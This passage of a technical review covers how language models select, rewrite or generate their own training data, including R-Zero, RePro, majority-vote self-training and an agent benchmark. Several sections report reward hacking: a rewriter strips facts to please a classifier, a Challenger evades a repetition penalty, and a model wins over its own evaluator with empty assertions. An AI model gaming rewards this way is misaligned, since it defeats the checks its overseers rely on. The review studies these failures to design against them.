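The selector is a small network with three layers. Its input is ten numbers about the text, rather than the text itself. Eight are distances to the validation examples, four measured between the language model's internal representations and four between gradients. The other two are the loss and the length of the gradient.

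In the test with mathematics problems, this selector found 98.58% of the unsafe examples in its training data and 97.96% in the unseen set, missing 16 and 23 respectively of 1,125 in each. School mathematics and harmful requests are easy to tell apart, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform on harder tasks. The contrast with 60% is more informative, because only the training objective and schedule differed.

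### A planted shortcut

A selector can also do well on its training data by relying on a feature that means nothing elsewhere. To test for this, Du and colleagues added three artificial features to each example. In the training data, these features correlated with whether the example was safe. In the unseen data, the correlation was reversed, so a selector that relied on them alone would have done worse than chance. The table shows the share of unsafe examples found after 20% and 80% of the training:

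| Shortcut and objective | Early, seen | Early, unseen | Late, seen | Late, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: value matching | 98.8% | 79.4% | 99.6% | 85.0% |
| Strong: ScaleBiO objective, fixed models | 98.0% | 72.4% | 84.7% | 46.3% |
| Strong: ScaleBiO objective, joint training | 93.4% | 78.8% | 76.0% | 32.4% |
| Weak: value matching | 98.0% | 91.5% | 98.8% | 93.6% |
| Weak: ScaleBiO objective, fixed models | 96.5% | 80.7% | 84.0% | 60.5% |
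| Weak: ScaleBiO objective, joint training | 91.6% | 82.4% | 75.6% | 55.6% |

Early in training, value matching was barely ahead of joint training on unseen data with the strong shortcut. Value matching later improved, while the joint selector fell to about the level of a random ranking. Value matching still scored 13 points lower with the strong shortcut (85.0%) than without a shortcut.

Du and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem about a selector that adds up two features, an easy one, which varies more closely with the values, and a hard one. Under ScaleBiO's objective, the gradient pushes each feature's coefficient by the feature's covariance with the values, multiplied by N/S. This push does not weaken as the selector learns, so the easy feature always gets the larger push and its lead never shrinks. Under squared error, the push depends on the remaining error, so it fades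 once the easy feature has explained what it can. The gap between the two features, measured in squared gradients, then shrinks by a constant factor at every step.

The theorem alone cannot explain the results in the table, and it is weaker evidence for value matching than the experiment is. If the two features are uncorrelated and both coefficients start at zero, the paper's formulas keep the coefficients in the ratio of the covariances under both objectives. The two selectors' scores then differ in size, but their rankings of the examples are identical throughout. The results probably come from things the theorem leaves out, such as the selector's additional layers and its final logistic function.

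### Transfer to other datasets and models

The practical test of a selector network is whether it works on data it has not trained on. Du and colleagues used two general collections of instructions, Alpaca with 52,002 examples and Dolly with 15,011. They looked for the examples most likely to damage a model's safety, fine-tuned a model on the 1,000 with the lowest scores, and measured how often it then gave harmful answers. A higher rate means that the selector was better at finding damaging data. The table gives averages over three target models, two collections and three sets of harmful requests:

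| Selector | Trained on the same collection | Trained on the other collection |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.3% | – |
| Bi-Anchoring, a heuristic | 42.6% | – |
| ScaleBiO objective, one weight per example | 37.4% | – |
| ScaleBiO objective, selector network | 32.7% | 23.9% |
| SEAL objective, selector network | 33.8% | 25.8% |
| Value matching | 53.6% | 48.5% |

When transferred to a new collection, the networks with the older objectives did worse than random choice, while value matching lost only five points. When Du and colleagues put ScaleBiO's objective into their pipeline, with the same fixed models, the average for one target model fell from 59.2% to 37.6%. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the squared-error fit.

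In the same comparison, ranking the examples directly by their values, without a selector network, gave only 41.0%. The network did better than the values it was trained on because each value depends partly on chance variation in the training of the two language models. A small network with a handful of inputs cannot reproduce that variation, so it learns what similar examples have in common. For these safety tests, the researchers also gave the selector an extra input recording whether a text contains numbers or words such as "list" and "calculate". They knew from earlier work that harmless examples of this kind can weaken a model's safety, so part of the selector's lead over the heuristic may come from this input.

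Bi-Anchoring, a heuristic that ranks examples by their distances to the validation examples and needs no trained selector, still did better than value matching in some settings. For one of the Llama models, the examples it chose from Alpaca led to harmful answers in 49.0%, 35.0% and 24.6% of cases on the three test sets, compared with 36.8%, 20.5% and 11.4% for value matching (higher is better in this comparison). Value matching was best, or tied for best, in 14 of the 18 comparisons.

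A selector can also learn from a smaller language model than the one that will use the data. Training was about six times as fast with a model of half a billion parameters instead of seven billion. Du and colleagues report that the rate of harmful answers fell from 59.2% to 45.9%, which is 77.5% of the original rate. But random choice already gives 28.4% for this target model, so the selector trained with the smaller model kept only about 57% of the increase over random choice. On the other collection it kept about 65%.

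The last test applied a selector trained on 50,000 instructions to the full collection of 197,000. A Llama model trained on the selector's top 10,000 examples solved 25.7% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 16.1% for a random 10,000 and 23.6% for RDS+, the best heuristic at that size. The differences on programming problems were too small to mean much. With 20,000 examples, RDS+ led by 29.7% to 29.1%, a difference of one problem out of 148.

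TESS also saved time, mostly because it trained on a sample. It took 13.4 hours, compared with 59.8 for ScaleBiO and 39.6 for SEAL with one weight per example. ScaleBiO and SEAL had to process the whole collection, about four times as much data, though SEAL took less time per example than TESS.

### What separate training gives up

The selector's choices don't affect the two language models in TESS, so they cannot distort the values, and there is no feedback loop. But the values also never improve. The bilevel formula identifies the examples that help a model trained on the selection, whereas TESS computes its values from models trained on everything, including the examples it will later reject. Its values may therefore be wrong for a model that never sees those examples.

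Valuing each text separately also ignores repetition. If a collection contains 100 near-copies of a useful text, all of them get nearly the same high score and may make up a tenth of a selection of 1,000. In joint training, the language model would learn most of their content from the first few copies, and the value of the rest would fall. An engineer who uses TESS should probably remove near-duplicates first.

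Fixed values also cannot adapt as a model learns. In a side experiment, Calian and colleagues gave DataRater information about the current state of the language model, and the weights it gave to different kinds of text then changed during training. *BLADE* can also adapt. It updates one of its two language models with every batch and the other in short, regular bursts, so the comparison between them stays current. Losing this flexibility may matter little for a one-off choice of fine-tuning data. It is more likely to matter in a long training run, where the model may learn nothing by the end from the text that was most useful at the start.

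### A good filter can be a bad reward

All these selectors choose among existing texts. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) instead trains a model to rewrite web pages so that more of them become good enough for training language models. The rewriter learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines a quality score with three checks on whether the new version is faithful to the original in meaning, layout and length.

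Yu and Xiong compared three candidates for the quality score:

- A fastText classifier, which judges a text by short sequences of words.
- DataMan, a language model that rates texts on criteria such as coherence and focus and gives an overall score.
- Training influence, which measures how much training on a text improves a language model on a set of reference tasks.

For filtering existing pages, fastText was clearly better than DataMan. Yu and Xiong trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the selected pages and averaged their results over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.286 with fastText, 0.256 with DataMan and 0.250 with random pages.

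The fastText classifier failed as a reward because it led to reward hacking. The rewriter found a style that the classifier rates highly, so the score rose quickly and stayed high while information disappeared from the text. One original page listed five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of 1915, including the number of dead from each country. The rewritten version described the page in an academic tone, saying that the text gives "a detailed account of the casualties", but left out every number.

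Training influence, the closest of the three scores to the real goal, failed as a reward in the opposite way. The reward stayed low, then dropped to zero when the rewriter stopped changing the texts. Yu and Xiong suggest that the score is too fine-grained for the rewriter to find changes that reliably raise it. The three faithfulness checks may have contributed, because an unchanged copy passes them all.

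DataMan was the reward that worked, although it was hardly better than chance as a filter. A model with 400 million parameters averaged 0.217 when half its training data was rewritten pages, and 0.190 when all of it was original pages. The faithfulness checks were still necessary. Without them, the DataMan score rose quickly, but the other three measures dropped and the trained model's average fell to 0.195. The rewriter trained without the checks also padded the Gallipoli page with several paragraphs of background, including a wrong date for the start of the campaign.

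The fastText result suggests that a selector has fewer ways to exploit a score than a model that writes text. A selector can only exploit scoring errors on texts already in the pool, which limits the harm. If a share q of the texts have undeservedly high scores and the selector keeps a share k of the pool, then at most q/k of the selection consists of such texts. DataRater kept a quarter of the Pile, so if 1% of the texts had undeservedly high scores, they would make up at most 4% of its selection. A model that rewrites text has no such limit, because it can change every page into one that the classifier scores too high.

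The limit gets weaker as the selection gets stricter. Choosing 1,000 examples from Alpaca keeps only 1.9% of it, so the same 1% of deceptive texts could make up more than half of the selection. The limit also doesn't prevent the other failures. ScaleBiO's objective spoiled a selector that could only choose among existing texts, and the word selectors in the previous section passed on the answer just by selecting existing words.

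Restricting a model to selection also has a drawback, because it can't use pages that need rewriting. Nearly two thirds of the rewritten pages that Yu and Xiong used for training came from originals that their filter would have thrown away. How much the restriction protects against reward hacking also depends on where the pool comes from. Calian and colleagues suggest using DataRater on synthetic text, which language models can produce in any quantity. A selector that keeps the highest-scoring of a million generated versions of a page can exploit errors in the score almost as freely as a model that writes the page itself.

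## Language models that choose or write their own training tasks

A model can also write its training tasks from scratch. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one language model and no training data. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, learns to answer them. The Challenger plays the selector's role, because it determines what the Solver trains on and its reward depends on the Solver's answers. Nothing outside the two models checks the questions or the answers.

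### A reward for questions that split the answers

Each round of R-Zero has three stages:

1. The Challenger trains for five steps while the Solver stays fixed. The Solver answers each new question ten times, and the Challenger's reward depends on how many of the answers agree.
2. The Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The Solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. A filter keeps the question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match that label.
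3. The Solver trains for 15 steps on the questions that remain. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not.

If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

R = max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − |C|/B)

where B is the number of questions in the batch and |C| is the number with similar wording to this one, including the question itself. Leaving this penalty aside, a question earns 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight do, and nothing if all ten do. Both models learn by GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

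Huang and colleagues justify the reward with a result about learning from right-or-wrong feedback. If p is the share of the Solver's answers to a question that are correct, a lower bound on how much the Solver can still learn from that question is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. R-Zero, however, has no correct answers to compare with, so it uses agreement among the Solver's answers instead.

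### Three good rounds

The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. Training the Challenger mattered, because the largest of these models reached only 44.4 with questions from an untrained one, according to the project page for *R-Zero*. Conventional training on labelled problems brought the same model to 49.0, about level with R-Zero's best round. R-Zero followed by training on the labelled problems produced scores of up to 51.3.

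Meanwhile, the labels got worse. Huang and colleagues checked the majority answers of the 4-billion-parameter model against those of two stronger models:

| Round | Correct according to GPT-4o | Correct according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| 4 | – | 42.2% |

The two checks differ by 8 to 14 points, so neither gives a precise error rate, but both show a steady decline. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to harder questions. A Solver frozen after the first round got 59% of that round's questions right and 47% of the third round's. But broken questions would also lower this score, because GPT-4o's answer to a question with no right answer is arbitrary.

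The decline began at different label error rates in different models. The smallest model had already passed its peak score when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8%. Results were worse when a single model served as both Challenger and Solver. Its score peaked after one round, and by the third only 32.6% of its labels were correct.

### A hard question and a broken one

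Suppose the Challenger writes a difficult counting problem whose answer is 84. Five of the Solver's ten attempts reach 84, and the other five make different mistakes. The Challenger then writes a question about the area of a triangle with sides of 5 and 7, with no other information. In five attempts, the Solver assumes a right angle between the two sides and answers 17.5. In the rest, it assumes something else. Both questions have p = ½, so both earn the full reward apart from the repetition penalty, and both pass the filter. The Solver is then trained to treat 17.5 as the correct answer to the triangle question, even though the question doesn't give enough information to determine the area.

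The reward depends only on how many answers match, which is the same for both questions. Sampling more answers would measure p more accurately but wouldn't help tell the questions apart. Leaving out a condition is also easier than inventing a sound, difficult problem, so training may well push the Challenger towards broken questions.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found such a drift. They sampled 200 questions from each of five R-Zero rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, judge whether each was valid. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

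The filter made this worse. Huang and colleagues expected it to remove ambiguous questions, on which few answers agree, but it also removes questions on which nearly all the answers agree, and many of those are presumably valid. In the fifth round, only 27.6% of the questions that passed were valid, so a broken question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. In the original three-round experiments, however, removing the filter lowered the mathematics score from 49.1 to 47.4, so the filter helped somewhat while most questions were still valid.

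The Challenger could also evade the repetition penalty, which compares wording, by repeating a problem with new names and numbers. By the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample of the filtered questions, and the penalty's grouping split the most common type across 22 groups. If a batch of 128 questions contained 44 of one type, the penalty would be 0.34 if they were all in one group, but only 0.016 if they were split evenly across 22.

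To measure the harm from broken questions, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. In one version, 507 questions were broken. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired those 507 while trying to keep their subject and difficulty. The model scored 46.2 before training, 46.5 after training on the version with broken questions, and 49.9 after training on the repaired version. GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model, may also have improved the questions in other ways, but the other 766 questions were valid and identical in both versions, and training on them together with the broken ones raised the score by only 0.3.

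### A Solver that can reject a question

Li and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, gives the Solver a way to object. Before the loop begins, the Solver trains on questions that GPT-5.6 Sol has checked, and learns to respond "INVALID" when a question is flawed. The Challenger's reward then becomes

R = ½ − u, if u > ½

R = N · min(s, 1 − s), otherwise

where u is the share of responses that reject the question. For questions that pass, the Solver gives a fresh set of answers, and s is the share that agree on the most common one. N is 1 if the question is new and 0 if it repeats another. To determine this, a frozen copy of the original model compares it with eight random questions from the same batch. In each round, the Solver also trains on a small, fixed proportion of the checked questions.

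Over ten rounds, the two methods diverged widely:

| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Best mathematics score | 49.1 (round 3) | 51.9 (round 10) |
| Score in round 10 (start: 46.2) | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Valid questions in round 1 | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions in round 10 | 49.0% | 94.5% or more |
| Correct majority answers to valid questions, round 10 | 2.1% | 54.7% |

The last row shows that R-Zero's Solver had stopped giving correct answers even to sound questions. R-Quest also collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but removing the novelty check instead caused only a mild decline, and it stayed above the starting score.

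The Solver is a strict judge. On 297 held-out questions, it rejected 86.4% of the invalid ones by the tenth round, but its balanced accuracy of 72.9% implies that it accepted only about 60% of the valid ones. Rejecting valid questions matters less than accepting invalid ones, because the Challenger can easily replace rejected questions. The Challenger could also learn to write flawed questions that the Solver accepts, but the validity figures in the table come from GPT-5.6 Sol, which took no part in the loop.

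Freezing R-Quest's validity judge lowered the best score in the first five rounds from 51.6 to 49.9, whereas Heidari and colleagues got better results when they froze the network that supplied their reward. One difference is that R-Quest's judge keeps training on reliable labels, so updating it brings in outside information as well as the Solver's own errors.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses human-written problems to stabilize the same loop. The Challenger receives a few of them as examples, and the Solver trains on medium-difficulty problems from both the human-written set and the Challenger's output.

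### Training on majority answers alone

R-Zero's Solver would be at risk even with perfect questions, because it trains on its own majority answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this part of the loop separately in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They used problems from existing collections and hid the answers from a seven-billion-parameter model. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and every solution that ended in the most common answer earned a reward of 1.

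At first this worked almost as well as training on the true answers. Peak accuracy on three held-out competition sets was roughly double the starting accuracy with each of the three training collections. For two of the collections, the peak was essentially the same as with true answers. For the third and hardest, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy reached about 75% of the final performance with true answers. It began to fall after 400 to 600 steps, while training on the true answers kept improving accuracy.

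The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. This policy maximizes the majority-vote reward, because 32 identical answers always agree.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from science questions. In one, the model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. Both times, it then gave 0 as its final answer and received the full reward.

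A model can learn something false without collapsing this far. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. This is the same confirmation bias as in pseudo-labelling, with a reward in place of a training label.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three safeguards:

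- **Early stopping.** They held out 1% of DAPO with its true answers, about 174 problems, and stopped when accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy on the other held-out sets peaked at almost the same step.
- **Fixed labels.** The original model answered every problem before training, and its majority answers remained the labels throughout. Training stayed stable and performed about as well as with constantly updated labels. A model that answers 0 to everything gains nothing from fixed labels unless they are 0 too.
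- **Easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO greatly delayed the collapse, and performance became comparable to training on all of DAPO with true answers. It made little difference whether they measured ease by true accuracy or by the size of the majority.

The last result contrasts with R-Zero, whose reward and filter both favour questions with divided answers, where the majority answer is least reliable.

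When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on a test set of only 30 problems, again without the answers, accuracy did not collapse. The model settled on one answer to each problem, after which every solution earned the same reward and there was nothing left to reinforce. They suggest that a large, constantly changing supply of problems makes the model more likely to give the same answer to every problem.

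### When wrong labels cancel out

The single-problem proof implies that a wrong majority can only become more entrenched, which makes the early success hard to explain. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains it by looking at whole batches. All problems share the same parameters, and in a batch of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest comes from the other problems, most of which may have correct labels.

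If errors are independent, they only slow training down. Let r be the true reward for an answer, 0 or 1, and suppose that each reward flips with probability ε. The expected reward is

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant ε, so with 30% of the rewards flipped, the expected update points in the same direction as the true one and is 40% as long. Summed over a batch, the noise grows with the square root of the batch size, while the signal grows in proportion to the batch size.

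Errors that follow a common rule do not cancel. Wilson and colleagues compared random flips with flips that depended on the length of the answer. They estimated the cosine between the expected update and the true one, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposing ones. (Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

| Rewards changed | At random | By answer length |
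|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

For majority-vote rewards, the estimate was within sampling error of 1 on all five models tested. Learning also carried over between problems. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of 66 difficult held-out problems that the original model's majority had answered incorrectly.

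But the advantage of true answers grew over time. The majority answer out of 64 was correct on 74.7% of 500 held-out problems before training, 77.2% after training with majority votes, and 84.5% after training with true answers. The accuracy of single answers rose by more similar amounts, 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 with true answers. Training with majority votes therefore mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it would have reached by voting.

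These runs lasted only 20 steps and used existing problems. Errors would probably not cancel in R-Zero's later rounds, because a few problem types make up most of the training set. If the Solver always fills in the same missing condition, its errors push the parameters in the same direction.

### A model that grades its own answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) bases the reward on a question about the answer instead of a vote. A model solves a problem, and an evaluator reads the solution and responds to "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the log probability that the evaluator assigns to "Yes". The evaluator can be another model, a frozen copy of the model being trained, or that model itself.

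When the model served as its own evaluator, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from about 30% to over 90%. In six repeated runs, accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained with true answers. A frozen copy of the model worked about equally well as the evaluator.

When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond this point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to persuade the evaluator by declaring its answer "the only logical conclusion" without any real argument, or by stating the answer repeatedly. Averaging the rewards from four evaluators, three of them frozen models from other families, made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the model found wording that most of them accepted.

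Giving the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the prompts before it judged the solutions worked better. Accuracy remained stable when it received answers for 10% of the prompts, and declined slightly but did not collapse when it received them for only 1%.

The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few prompts with true answers are enough. Suppose a persuasive phrase raises the evaluator's probability of "Yes" for a wrong solution from 0.90 to 0.99. That adds 0.095 to the reward, or 9.4 over 99 prompts. On the hundredth prompt, the evaluator has the true answer and gives "Yes" a probability of only 0.0001, so the wrong solution scores 9.2 below a correct one. In this invented example, the gain and the loss nearly cancel. If the reward were the probability itself, the phrase would gain 8.9 on the 99 prompts and lose at most 1 on the hundredth.

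### Choosing among problems with known answers

If every problem has a reference answer, the selector can choose problems while a program checks the solutions. Solutions that agree on a wrong answer then earn no reward, which removes the feedback loop that caused the collapse on DAPO. Some problems in the collection may still have wrong reference answers, but the selector cannot create more of them.

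A checker does not guarantee a better model in the short run. Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero with Absolute Zero, which trains a model on programming tasks that the model writes and checks the solutions by running the code. R-Zero's mathematics average was 1.0 to 3.5 points higher on all four base models. However, R-Zero's training questions were mathematical, and the comparison stopped after three rounds, before most of the decline.

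Selecting among checked problems is worthwhile because many of them teach the model nothing at a given point in training. GRPO learns from differences within a group of answers to the same problem, so a problem that the model always or never solves produces no update. This was true of 92 of the 256 problems in Wilson and colleagues' first batch when graded against the true answers, even with 16 attempts at each. A selector that predicts success rates could replace such problems with ones of medium difficulty.

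This selector can still neglect whole kinds of problem, even when the program marks every answer correctly. Suppose that early in training, each attempt at a geometry problem has a 5% chance of success. The probability that all 16 attempts at a problem fail is then 44%, and after a few such failures the selector may rate geometry as hopeless and stop choosing it. Practice in algebra might later raise the success rate in geometry to 30%, but the selector can't detect the improvement without new attempts. The transparent raincoats disappeared from the shop's training data in a similar way.

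The remedy is exploration: reserving part of each batch for problems chosen regardless of their score. If a tenth of a 256-problem batch is random and geometry makes up 2% of the collection, a geometry problem appears about once every two batches. This leaves most of the batch to be chosen by score, but it updates the estimate for geometry slowly. A selector could also prioritize problems that the model has not attempted recently, because their scores are the most likely to be out of date.

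### An AI agent as the selector

An AI agent, a language model that uses software tools over many steps, can take over the selector's work altogether. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoRSI-Gym*, gave agents five rounds to improve a small language model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It searches Hugging Face, a public collection of datasets, and downloads examples.
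2. It selects up to 40,000 examples with a total of 15 million tokens (words or parts of words), and chooses some of the training settings.
3. It picks the original model or one from an earlier round, and a fixed program fine-tunes that model on the selection.
4. It receives the new model's scores on five proxy tests of 150 to 200 questions each, along with the model's answers, and revises its notes for the next round.

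The agent's own parameters never change, so it learns only through its notes and the record of its earlier work. The proxy tests are its validation set. After the last round, Wang and colleagues test the models on questions that the agent never had access to.

The best agent was Claude Code with Opus 5. The table shows its held-out results for a four-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs. In the last column, a person chose which examples to use from those an agent had found.

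| Subject | Before | Last round | Round with best proxy score | Person selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65.3 | 58.7 | 61.0 | 72.5 |
| Science | 31.9 | 30.1 | 33.3 | 25.9 |
| Medicine | 39.4 | 40.8 | 43.7 | 40.4 |
| Finance | 24.5 | 22.7 | 24.5 | 28.0 |
| Code | 65.0 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 66.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 44.5 | 46.9 | 46.5 |

The last model was worse on average than the one the agent had started with, while the model with the best proxy score was better. Across all three base models, the average gains were about 1.0 point for the last model and 2.3 points for the one with the best proxy score. For Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, they were about 0.3 and 0.6 points. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, the best proxy score came before the last round. Saving every model and returning to the one with the best proxy score is therefore a useful safeguard, and with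 only five candidates, the bias from picking the highest score should be small.

Wang and colleagues found that proxy and held-out scores generally moved in the same direction. In one Codex run, the held-out code score rose by up to 11 points while the proxy score stayed within three points of its starting value. Validation overfitting would produce the opposite pattern. The agents never received the correct answers to the proxy questions, and a program rejected any training example that shared a sequence of 13 tokens with a test question, though a close paraphrase could still pass.

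The largest gain was on held-out medical questions, where one base model rose from 23.7% to 38.5%. Some of this improvement came from learning to end its answers with the letter of an option, which it had often failed to do. Agents were told that learning a test's answer format would not help their final result. But in four of the five subjects, all except code, the proxy and held-out questions come from the same benchmark, so a format learned for one also helps on the other.

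Agents also made poor choices without exploiting a test. In one run, Claude Code picked short mathematics solutions because more of them fitted into the token limit. The trained model's answers became shorter, and its mathematics score fell by 20.1 points. In the next round, the agent went back to the original model and trained it on long solutions. The score rose above its starting level with a seventh as many examples.

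This correction worked because the damage appeared in the proxy scores. Neglect of a data source does not appear there, and the agents added fewer and fewer new datasets as the rounds went on. Their choices also depended little on the model they were training. The overlap between the datasets in two runs of the same agent was 0.25 when the base models differed and 0.23 when they were the same, where 1 means identical lists.

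When a person made the final selection, the average score was higher than the best agent's on two of the three base models and slightly lower on the third, the one in the table. The difference was largest in mathematics on one model, where the person's selection raised the score from 38.9 to 65.7 and all three agents' selections lowered it. The agents could see previews and open any example in full, but they opened none in 49 of the 50 rounds for which Wang and colleagues logged this.
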